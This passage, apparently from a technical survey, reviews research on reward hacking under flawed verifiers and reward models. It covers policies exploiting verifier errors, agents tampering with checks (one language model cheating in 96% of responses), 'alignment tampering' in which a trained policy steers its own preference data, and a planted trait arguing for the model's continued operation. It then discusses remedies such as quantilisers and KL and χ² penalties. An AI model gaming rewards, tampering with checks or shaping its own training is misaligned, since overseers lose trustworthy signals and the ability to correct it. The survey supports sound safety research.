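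Tampering can also disrupt learning in much simpler agents. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to pick up a key and open a door in a small grid world. Besides the task reward, the agents received a bonus for satisfying artificial needs, such as seeing something new. An evolutionary search had chosen the details of the bonus because they helped agents learn. All 20 runs solved the task when agents had no way to tamper, but only 4 of 20 did when Metoyer added an action that reset all the needs at once and gave the agent the bonus. In a separate set of runs without the bonus, 8 of 20 succeeded, so a bonus open to tampering appears to have been worse than none.

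The extra reward from resetting was small. Agents earned an average bonus of 0.637 per episode with the reset action and 0.592 without it, out of a maximum of about 0.640. Late in training, they chose reset for 7.9% of their actions, less than the 14.3% expected from random choices among seven actions. Their behaviour remained close to random, perhaps because they could collect the bonus without making progress towards the key and the door.

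### Measuring true reward exactly

Two papers from November 2026 use tasks small enough for a computer to work out the true reward of every response. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a model explains an access decision by naming the facts that led a set of rules to allow or block a request. A program computes exactly which facts matter and checks each explanation against them. Training on this exact reward raised the score on new sets of rules from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

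The experimenters then weakened the verifier in several ways and found four kinds of outcome:

- One verifier checked only whether the named facts were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to add irrelevant facts, and its observed reward reached 0.940 while its true reward fell to 0.667.
- Another checked only whether the model said "allow" or "block" correctly. Nearly every response did, so 137 of 150 training steps had no differences in reward to learn from, and the true reward ended at 0.714.
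- Random mistakes in reading which facts the model named weakened the training signal.
- A verifier that confused a few related facts did no measurable harm. The model reached 0.844.

Before training, the experimenters measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. This selection error was 0.208 for the verifier that ignored irrelevant facts and 0.030 for the one that confused related facts. The error predicted the kind of outcome when combined with whether a verifier overrates or underrates explanations and how often its reward reaches the maximum in a short trial. In repeat experiments, the verifier that ignored irrelevant facts did harm in all 10 comparisons, but the amount of harm varied too much to predict.

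Li and colleagues kept the verifier's false-positive rate fixed and changed only how many problems shared an error. They used 64 multiplication problems, and the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. The hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, began at about 0.128. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 after training. When all 64 had the same one, the hack fraction rose to 0.160, and accuracy was 84% instead of 97%.

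The average was 0.160, but the ten runs ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56, and half ended below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, the hack fraction rose in all ten runs, by 0.60 on average. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the effect of sharing, which supports the explanation that updates on one problem change the answers to others. Which errors a developer repairs also matters, since two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

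### Error rates that move

Egashira and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a fixed verifier's error rates can change. They measured a rise in wrong acceptances using an artificial fault and an exact checker. The evidence is less direct for verifiers in practical use. Gupta and Joshi report that the true-negative rate (the share of wrong answers rejected) of one such verifier, which works without a reference answer, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers became stronger. The false-positive rate therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83, and J would stay positive only if the verifier accepted more than 83% of correct answers. But the measurement compared different models producing the answers, outside reinforcement learning, so it does not show how quickly the rate would change in a single training run.

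A medical experiment in the same survey followed one policy through training, with a weak judge that scored answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Rad and colleagues allow for changing error rates and note that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. A positive J before training therefore does not guarantee that learning will stay in the right direction.

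### Which noise model each experiment fits

The contradictions largely disappear when one asks what decided which rewards were false and whether the policy could make them more common.

| Experiment | Source of false rewards | Closest model | What happened to the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, random flips | Chance | Random classification noise, with errors shared across a group in some versions | Fixed rate by design |
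| Rad and colleagues | Chance, at different rates for correct and wrong answers | Class-conditional noise | Fixed error rates by design |
| Zhang | Gaps in a fixed test suite | Corruption fixed to particular responses | Stayed level or declined |
| Egashira and colleagues, "python" | A fault that the policy can trigger | Corruption fixed to particular responses, with a learnable trigger | The policy learned to cause them |
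| Helff and colleagues | A shortcut that the verifier accepts | The same | Grew after about step 250 |
| Li and colleagues | One accepted wrong answer per problem | The same, with errors shared across problems | Fell or rose, depending on sharing and learning rate |
| Khalifa and colleagues; Metoyer | The learner's changes to the check or to what it reads | Tampering | Cheating became dominant in some language models; resetting disrupted the grid-world agents |

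The random-flip experiments come closest to the classical theory, but the Llama collapse shows that a positive J is not enough for success in practice. Zhang's test suite breaks the Massart model's limit on individual errors, as does any fixed test suite with gaps. However, the share of false rewards stayed roughly constant, so a worst-case model with a fixed corruption rate fits better. If all 8.37 points of inflated reward were false, an adversary who corrupted that share of rewards could hide a difference of about 9 points between two models. The measured loss was only 0.20 points, consistent with the observation that the policy never learned to seek out the errors.

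In a study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. This resembles agnostic noise, where someone chooses the false labels before learning begins. Unlike fresh random flips, these errors do not average out with repetition, so the harm they cause is compatible with the tolerance that Plesner and colleagues measured.

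Guarantees that assume a fixed corruption rate are least useful when the learner causes the errors. Only 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples used by Khalifa and colleagues showed cheating, so the data set would seem nearly clean. But after reinforcement learning, 96% of one model's responses were cheating, far above the 50% at which false data can completely hide the true pass rate.

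## When the learner's outputs train the next reward model

Unlike a fixed test suite, a reward model is usually retrained as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies the resulting loop. In each round, annotators compare responses from the current policy, the developer trains a reward model on the comparisons, and training against that model produces the policy that generates the next round's responses.

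Retraining is meant to keep the reward model accurate as the policy's responses change. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of retraining with a small policy, using a larger reward model in place of human annotators. The retrained reward models became more accurate, and the policy gained less false reward from their errors. Keeping all the old comparisons worked much better than the alternatives, though some false reward remained with every method. Retraining can repair a reward model if the new comparisons reveal its errors.

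### Honest comparisons and a wrong reward

Hahm and colleagues study errors that the comparisons don't reveal. They call it alignment tampering when the model in training influences the preference data so that training strengthens an unwanted trait. They built the policy described earlier, whose good responses keep mentioning "AI", by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on helpful, safe answers that contain the word and unhelpful, harmful ones that don't. To imitate a hidden flaw, they tied this behaviour to prompts containing "can you". The tuned model used "AI" in 42.4% of its responses to those prompts and 11.8% of its other responses.

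They then trained this model in the usual way. It wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst of each four became a pair. "AI" appeared only in the preferred response in 41.21% of pairs, and only in the rejected response in 0.12%. Human annotators produced a similar split on 1,000 prompts, at 36.05% and 1.31%. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it preferred the response without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two responses had similar content.

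The reward model trained on these pairs favoured the word. Given two responses with similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of cases, and the average lead was 0.61 points. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the policy against the reward model, raised the share of responses with the word from 19.4% to 100%. So did direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Best-of-16 sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses, raised the share from 20% to 60%. It also amplified nine other traits that the researchers planted in separate models, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and arguments for the model's own continued operation.

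The amplification depends on how the trait is linked to quality. When the researchers made responses with "AI" only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 sampling raised the word's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they made the two kinds about equally good, the share did not rise.

A reward model without the bias does not prevent the problem. Four public reward models preferred responses without "AI" when the content was similar, yet selecting with them still increased the word's share, because they picked the better responses and this policy's better responses contained the word. The biased comparisons also had an effect of their own. When ordinary models, in which the word had no link to quality, were trained against reward models fitted to the tampered data, the word's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These increases are much smaller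 than the rise to 100%, so the policy's own pairing of the word with quality probably caused much of that rise.

Hahm and colleagues created that pairing deliberately, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

### A corruption rate close to zero

In a label-noise model, corruption is the number of wrong labels, and almost none of these comparisons are labeled wrongly. A helpful answer that mentions "AI" too often is still better than a harmful answer that doesn't. Annotators disagree about some pairs, as in any preference data, but this does not explain the bias. GPT-4.1's own slight preference was against the word.

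The theory of corrupted preference labels therefore has nothing to correct here, and one of its methods, trimmed maximum likelihood, could make the problem worse. It discards the comparisons that fit the reward model worst, which would probably include the 0.12% of pairs in which the response with "AI" lost. Those pairs are among the few that count against the word.

Correct labels can leave the reward undetermined. Suppose the learned reward is a × quality + w × word, where "word" is 1 if the response contains "AI" and 0 otherwise. In every pair, let the better response be 3 points higher in quality and be the only one to contain "AI". Its reward is then 3 higher than the other response's under both the true reward (a = 1, w = 0) and a false one (a = 2/3, w = 1). The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives every label the same 95% probability under both, so more pairs of this kind cannot show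 which is right.

Responses of equal quality that differ in whether they contain the word would supply the missing information. The strongest guarantee for corrupted preferences assumes that the data cover every direction in feature space, and this assumption fails here even though the labels are clean. In the experiment, the word and quality were imperfectly linked, so the reward model could partly separate them. A model given only the word's presence or absence would have scored responses with the word about ln(41.21/0.12) = 5.8 points higher, far more than the measured difference of 0.61.

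If the word deserves no credit, every response that contains it receives a false bonus. If we count only this error, the share of the policy's responses with a false reward, ε(π), rises from 19.4% to 100% during PPO. A low corruption rate among the labels does not limit this share.

### Why more comparisons did not help

Hahm and colleagues also tried repeated retraining. In each round they collected new comparisons from the best policy so far, added them to the old ones, and trained a new reward model. In the second and third rounds, the word spread about as fast as in the first. By the fifth, it spread much more slowly, but quality also improved much more slowly.

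By that point, 64.5% of the pairs had "AI" in both responses, up from 3.1%. A bonus that both responses receive cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so these pairs provide no information about the word. When only one response contained "AI", it still won more than 99% of the time. The new data diluted the evidence in favour of the word without contradicting it. Retraining worked better for Wolf and colleagues, probably because their overrated responses were worse, so new comparisons could expose them.

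Reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features showed the same trade-off under PPO. With InfoRM and RRM, at most 59% and 67% of responses, respectively, contained the word, but the policies beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, produced a policy that won more than 90% of the time but used the word in every response.

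One warning sign was that responses to prompts containing "can you" formed two clusters in the model's internal representations, one with high rewards and one with low. A statistical test for such clusters flagged 50 of 200 prompts, compared with 2 of 200 for an ordinary model. The test is still weak as a practical detector, with a false-positive rate of 56%.

### The steering term

Ordinary policy training treats the current reward model as fixed, although the policy's responses will change the next one. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what this leaves out. They describe the loop as a game between a leader and a follower. The policy, with parameters θ, moves first. The reward model then takes the parameters φ*(θ) that minimise its training loss on the policy's responses. If J is the policy's usual objective,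 learned reward minus a KL penalty, the leader's full objective is

F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

A change in θ affects F in two ways, so the chain rule gives two terms:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ).

Ordinary training uses only the first. The second is the steering term, the change in reward that comes from the policy's effect on the next reward model. For a single response y to a prompt x, the full gradient is the same as ordinary training on the reward

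r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

Here I(x, y), the influence of the response, is the shift in the reward model's parameters when y gets slightly more weight in the training data. The vector g is the direction of parameter shift that raises the policy's average reward fastest.

Computing the influence exactly requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's loss, which is impractical for large models. Gauthier and colleagues replace that matrix with the identity and count only a response's effect on its own score. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the correction becomes

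−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where U is the true reward and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the score of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. Suppose one response scores 8 but is truly worth 5, while another scores 7 and is worth 7. If ‖∇r‖² is 1 and the correction has weight 0.5, the first score falls to 6.5 and the second response wins.

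The exact steering term is less clearly beneficial than this simplified version. The full objective is still the learned reward, measured after retraining, so any response that makes the next reward model's scores too high receives a bonus, as Gauthier and colleagues note. Restoring the exact term could therefore encourage the tampering that Hahm and colleagues describe. The simplified correction avoids this because it compares each score with the true reward.

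### When dropping the term leads to collapse

Without the steering term, the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated responses. Gauthier and colleagues call it alignment collapse when this cycle keeps the policy away from the well-aligned solution.

They prove this can happen in a simple case. An action is a list of numbers y, the reward model scores it as w · y, and large actions carry a cost. The policy's best action under the reward model is always a multiple of w. When the reward model learns from that action, its update adds another multiple of w, so the direction of w never changes. The policy can therefore only move along the line set by the reward model's random starting weights. That line almost certainly misses the truly best action, and the policy overshoots even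 the best point on the line. The reward model learns only from correct scores, but they all come from actions on that line.

Simulations with a neural reward model show that collapse is avoidable. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units stayed far from the best action, but widening the layers to 256 units largely removed the problem. The small network also came close to the best action when it trained on every past sample, though training on the latest 500 samples instead of only the latest one did not reliably help. The danger is therefore greatest when the reward model is too simple for the true reward or is trained without older data.

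Gauthier and colleagues call their correction foresighted policy optimization. They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B, with a frozen copy of the same model in place of human annotators. The copy rated each response by the probability it assigned to the wording. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight responses to one prompt and trained on the one with the highest corrected score. Another model judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the corrected policy beat the ordinarily trained one 63.2% of the time.

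That version consults the stand-in annotator about every candidate response, which would be expensive with human annotators. A cheaper version estimates the error from how much the reward model's scores changed in its last update. It won 54.6% of the comparisons that were not ties, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. This result is the better guide to practical use, but the advantage is small and comes from a single training run per method.

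The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount and so has a single minimum. The researchers checked this assumption at 81 points in a neural-network simulation, and it failed at all of them. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with the inverted matrix. In the language-model test, the researchers trained only the reward model's final linear layer, for which the loss is at least convex.

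### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalised a wider problem that includes this loop. A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ), and retraining picks the parameters that minimise the loss on those data. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

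Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let s be the sensitivity, so that changing the parameters by a distance Δ moves the data distribution by at most sΔ. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least total distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Let m be the strength of the loss's convexity, and L a limit on how fast its gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

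s < m/L.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most sL/m. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. If the model predicts 1, every outcome is 0, so the next model learns to predict 0. Every outcome is then 1, and the predictions alternate forever.

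A stable model need not be the best one. In one of their examples, a coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ + sθ, and the model predicts ½ + θ. With μ = s = 0.2, retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the prediction of 75% is exactly right. The average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.33, where the model predicts 83% and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. That prediction is less well calibrated, but its error is lower because it makes the coin more predictable. Ordinary retraining leaves out this effect, just as ordinary policy training leaves out the steering term.

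Later work relaxes the condition by allowing mixtures. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines stability for a developer who draws one of several models at random for each deployment. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower loss on the combined data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result for such mixtures that holds however the data respond. In the alternating example, a developer could predict 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half. Zeros and ones would then be equally common, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better.

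The next reward model is trained on comparisons between responses from a policy that was itself trained against the current reward model. With a weak KL penalty, a small change in reward moves the policy further and so changes these data more. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related method in which each round multiplies a response's starting probability by exp(b × its average chance of winning a comparison), then rescales. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 60% of the time. If b = 5 and the starting policy writes both equally often, one round raises A's share to 62%. It stays there if every round starts from the same reference policy. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest policy each time, A's share passes 99% after ten rounds, although annotators still prefer A only 60% of the time. The paper also proves that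 such loops can oscillate when preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Other settings guarantee convergence.

The training loop can settle while the reward is still wrong. Once every response contains "AI", changing how much credit the reward model gives the word doesn't change how well it fits new comparisons. The loss on those comparisons is flat in that direction and therefore not strongly convex, so a reward model that overrates the word can be stable.

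Hahm and colleagues' problem therefore also falls outside the guarantee that Pollatos and colleagues give for their retraining method in performative reinforcement learning. The method tolerates Huber contamination as long as less than half of each batch is false. It estimates each coordinate of a gradient by finding the median, keeping the share 1 − ε of values closest to it, and averaging those. It also mixes some random exploration into every policy to secure the coverage that the guarantee requires.

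They tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid where a cell gives less reward the more often the policy visits it. When 1% of the data was false, retraining with ordinary averaging swung more widely as the false rewards grew larger, while the robust method was almost unaffected. Raising the share of false data increased the error of both methods. In alignment tampering, however, the share of false labels is close to zero from the start. Trimming cannot supply the missing comparisons, and exploration would help only if it produced good responses without the word.

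## Limiting how far the policy moves from a trusted starting point

The classical guarantees need a known limit on ε(π), the share of responses with a false reward. A developer can get one by measuring this share on the starting policy π₀ and restricting how far training can move the policy from π₀.

Suppose no response may become more than κ times as likely as it was under π₀. Then

ε(π) = Σ π(y) × e(y) ≤ Σ κ × π₀(y) × e(y) = κ × ε(π₀),

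where e(y) is 1 if the reward for y is false and 0 otherwise. With a starting rate of 0.1% and κ = 10, at most 1% of responses can have a false reward, however well the policy has learned where the errors are. Huber contamination at that rate can hide a difference of only about 1 percentage point between two pass rates. No looser cap gives the same protection. If some response becomes more than κ times likelier, and the verifier's only error happens to be on that response, the corruption rate rises by more than a factor of κ.

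Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, automatically satisfies such a cap. It can return a response y only if y is among the N draws. The probability of this is at most N × π₀(y), so κ is at most N. In the running example, the share of accepted errors could therefore rise from 2% to at most 32% at N = 16. In the earlier example, where accepted errors receive higher rewards than correct programs, the actual share is 27.6%.

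The bound assumes that e(y) does not change. If a response tampers with the test suite and the change persists, later responses face a different check, and the rate measured on π₀ no longer applies.

### Choosing at random among the best options

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, an agent that ranks the options in a base distribution by expected reward and picks at random from the top share, such as the top 10%. With a 10% share, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if nobody can specify the harm. No other policy under the same tenfold cap earns more expected reward, because the quantiliser gives the best options all the probability that the cap allows.

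In the running example, the suite accepts 40% of programs, and 2% of all programs are wrong but accepted. Choosing at random among the accepted programs is quantilising with κ = 1/0.4 = 2.5. The bound on the chance of choosing a wrong program is therefore 2.5 × 2% = 5%, which is exactly the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If these wrong programs earn slightly more than correct ones, they all fall in the top 10% of programs. Choosing at random from that 10% means κ = 10, and the wrong programs' share is 10 × 2% = 20%, which again equals the bound.

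*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when such guarantees hold. It splits the true reward into the measured reward and an unmeasured part, and assumes that the unmeasured part lowers the base distribution's true reward by at most k on average. If the unmeasured part can only lower the true reward, a quantiliser's true reward is at least its measured reward minus κk. If the unmeasured part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. This is because a few hidden benefits may have offset large hidden harms in the base distribution, and a quantiliser may drop those benefits while keeping the harms.

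Carey also trained quantilisers on human demonstrations of three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In all three, they beat agents that maximised the flawed reward, but only the top-1% version in a hopping-robot task was substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilisers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee.

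The cap must cover a whole response or episode. If each of 1,000 steps can become 1.01 times as likely, the complete sequence can become about 21,000 times as likely. Quantilising each step separately is safe if harm adds up across steps, but not if it comes from a particular combination of them.

### A regret bound with corrupt states

Everitt and colleagues applied quantilisation to the corrupt reward MDP, in which some states always report a false reward. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If q of the |S| states are corrupt and δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), its long-run regret per step is at most

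1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

When 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold δ is about 0.968. At least about 3.2% of states pass it, and at most 0.1% are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most about 3.2%. Otherwise it earns at least 0.968 per step. Its average true reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.938, and its regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, agents that settle on the single most promising state can have regret close to 1.

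The theorem assumes the easy environments described earlier, in which the agent can move freely among finitely many states and high rewards are common enough that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states pass the threshold. It also assumes that the designer knows q well enough to set that threshold and that the false rewards never change. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent's actions can influence the false rewards.

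Ordinary randomness in reinforcement learning does not give the same protection. Suppose one of 100 actions leads to an honest state worth 0.9, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action that looks best, which leads to the corrupt state, and 99% of its random picks lead there too. A softmax learner gives more probability to actions with higher estimated value, so it favours the same 99. A quantiliser whose threshold admits both states chooses at random between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it picks the honest one half the time.

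Everitt and colleagues compared these learners on a grid of 25 tiles, one of them corrupt. With four good tiles, the average true reward was 0.01 for ε-greedy Q-learning, 0.11 for softmax and 0.77 for a quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8. The quantiliser's results varied widely because one unlucky draw leaves it on the corrupt tile. With one good tile, the same quantiliser averaged 0.05.

Most tasks do not let an agent collect reward by staying in one place, so a general quantiliser must choose among policies. It assigns each candidate policy its own set of rewarding states, with no overlap, and picks each policy with probability proportional to the size of its set. Without this separation, many of the high-reward policies it samples from could get their reward from the same corrupt state. The quantiliser must first estimate the value of every stationary policy, and even a 25-tile grid with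 five actions has 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, deterministic ones. Everitt and colleagues call this version unsuitable for practical use. Its guarantee is also weak when the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* partly answers this with a polynomial-time algorithm for a different formulation, which limits an unknown cost by its average under a reference distribution. The algorithm does not make the disjoint-set version practical.

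### What a KL penalty permits

To keep a language model near its starting policy, developers usually penalise the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained policy's responses. A density-ratio cap of κ implies a KL divergence of at most ln κ, but a low KL divergence does not imply a low cap, because a large ratio adds only its logarithm to the average.

If the starting policy shows some behaviour 1% of the time, a policy that always shows it can be only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), from the start. In the running example, where 2% of the starting policy's answers are accepted errors, a policy that always makes such errors can be 3.9 nats away. In the earlier reweighting example, the policy with 28% accepted errors was just 1.2 nats from the start.

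Recent training runs often omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, drops it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) follows that recipe, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as other models trained without the penalty.

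Studies of such runs may report KL per token, as *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does. These numbers are easy to misread because a per-token average that looks negligible can accompany a complete change in one behaviour. The KL of a whole response is the expected sum over its tokens, so 4.6 nats spread over 8,000 tokens, the maximum length in *Sparse but Critical*, averages 0.0006 nats per token.

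With a KL penalty, the policy still diverges further wherever the extra reward outweighs the penalty, so the penalty also does not fix the KL in advance. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether a KL penalty would stop Llama-3.1-8B from exploiting a weak judge. It tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, as well as no penalty, and scored the resulting policies with a stronger judge. The policies showed similar reward hacking at every setting.

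### Heavy-tailed reward errors

When rewards have no upper limit, even a KL close to zero may not limit a policy's average reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With such rewards, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL from the starting policy.

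Suppose that errors in the reward model make the reward exceed x with probability 1/x³ under the starting policy. A new policy raises the chance of a reward above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. This adds about 15 to its average reward, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.02 nats. A policy that targets rewards above a million can get the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e^(−x) instead, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of close to 15 nats, however high the rewards the policy targeted. In the first case, where the reward is heavy-tailed, the new policy behaves as before at least 99.9% of the time, so its true reward hardly changes unless true rewards can also be extreme.

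These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Scores from the two reward models tested mostly looked light-tailed. A search for extreme inputs to one, Starling 7B-alpha, found a text that Llama 2 would almost never write. Using it for 1% of responses would move the policy 13.35 nats from Llama 2 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search did not cover all possible texts, so more extreme ones may exist.

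The assumption that the error is independent of quality is harder to justify. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but can be large only for mediocre responses. Mediocre responses then get the highest scores, so strong selection on the score does not improve quality, even though the error has light tails.

The heavy-tailed failure cannot happen when the reward is bounded, as it is for a verifier that gives 0 or 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the corruption rate can rise by at most √(KL/2). This is a useful guarantee when the KL is very small, since the limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats. At 4.6 nats the limit exceeds 100 percentage points, so it gives no guarantee.

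### Penalising χ² divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL with χ² divergence, the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the trained policy's responses. It grows with the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it penalises responses that were rare under π₀ much more heavily. Every policy with κ = 10 has a χ² of at most 9 and a KL of at most 2.3 nats. At a starting corruption rate of 0.1%, the three limits allow very different outcomes:

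| Limit on the policy | Highest possible corruption rate |
|---|---|
| No response more than 10 times likelier | 1% |
| χ² of at most 9 | 9.6% |
| KL of at most 2.3 nats | 43% |

Their theorem covers rewards of any size. Let r be the correlation between true and observed reward under the starting policy, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards. If training raises the average true reward by G and the average observed reward by G̃, then

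G/σ ≥ (1/r) × (G̃/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

In the running example, r is 0.96. A policy that writes only accepted programs, in their original proportions, has an observed reward of 1 and a χ² of 1.5. The theorem guarantees that its true reward is at least 0.82, and the actual value is 0.95. A policy that writes only incorrect programs that are accepted also has an observed reward of 1, but its χ² is 49. The theorem guarantees nothing for this policy, and its true reward is zero.

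For tasks with several steps, the theorem compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Comparing only their choices within each state can miss the damage. In a simulation of diabetes care, the observed reward counted the cost of insulin, and a policy learned to give slightly less insulin at each step. Each choice was close to the starting policy's, but glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost none of the penalties that compare only action choices can guarantee the true reward. For a language model that writes a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

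The visit frequencies have no simple formula, so the researchers train a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, and use its output to estimate the penalty. They tested the method in five environments, with five runs per setting. These are the median true rewards in four of them, at the penalty strength that worked best for each method (higher is better):

| | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) | Language model |
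|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

Either penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The χ² penalty made a large difference for glucose control, but its advantage for the language model was small compared with the variation between runs. Picking the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which a developer does not have. The theorem suggests σ̃√(1 − r²), but r also depends on the true reward. In the experiments, the χ² penalty on states and actions worked well over a wider range of strengths, which makes a good strength easier to guess.

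### The cost of staying close

A cap that limits accepted errors also limits correct responses in the same way. If the starting model solves a hard task 0.1% of the time, κ = 10 lets it reach at most 1%. Reaching 50% requires κ of at least 500, which would also let an accepted error that starts at 0.1% reach 50%. The limit on selective control that Moya and colleagues proved therefore applies to the cap as well as the KL penalty.

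A KL limit has a similar drawback. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses, then trained a policy on it without a KL penalty. The policy performed well despite a large KL divergence from the starting policy, so a tight limit would have excluded it.

Developers can let the policy move further by periodically replacing the reference policy with the latest one, but the caps then multiply. After ten rounds with κ = 2, a response can be up to 1,024 times as likely as it was originally.

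To use the bound, the developer must also know the starting rate. If an accurate check of 3,000 responses finds no false rewards, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If the starting rate is already high, only a small κ can limit it. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, 19.4% of the policy's responses contained the overrated word "AI" before training against the reward model, so any κ above about 5.2 would have allowed the word in every response.

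A measured rate applies only to the kinds of prompt in the sample, and the starting policy may be less trustworthy on others. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a starting policy that has learned to imitate trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator cannot be sure what those people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of 1%, a trained policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the starting policy in that situation.

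Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour. After an event that has never occurred before, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward, and its KL divergence from the imitator depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the event. More demonstrations help only extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. They also fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty for moving away from the Mixtral-8x7B base model, and it exploited simple behaviours that the base model had not ruled out. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which keeps the formal guarantee but currently requires too much computation to be practical.

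## Feedback that the learner's actions do not corrupt

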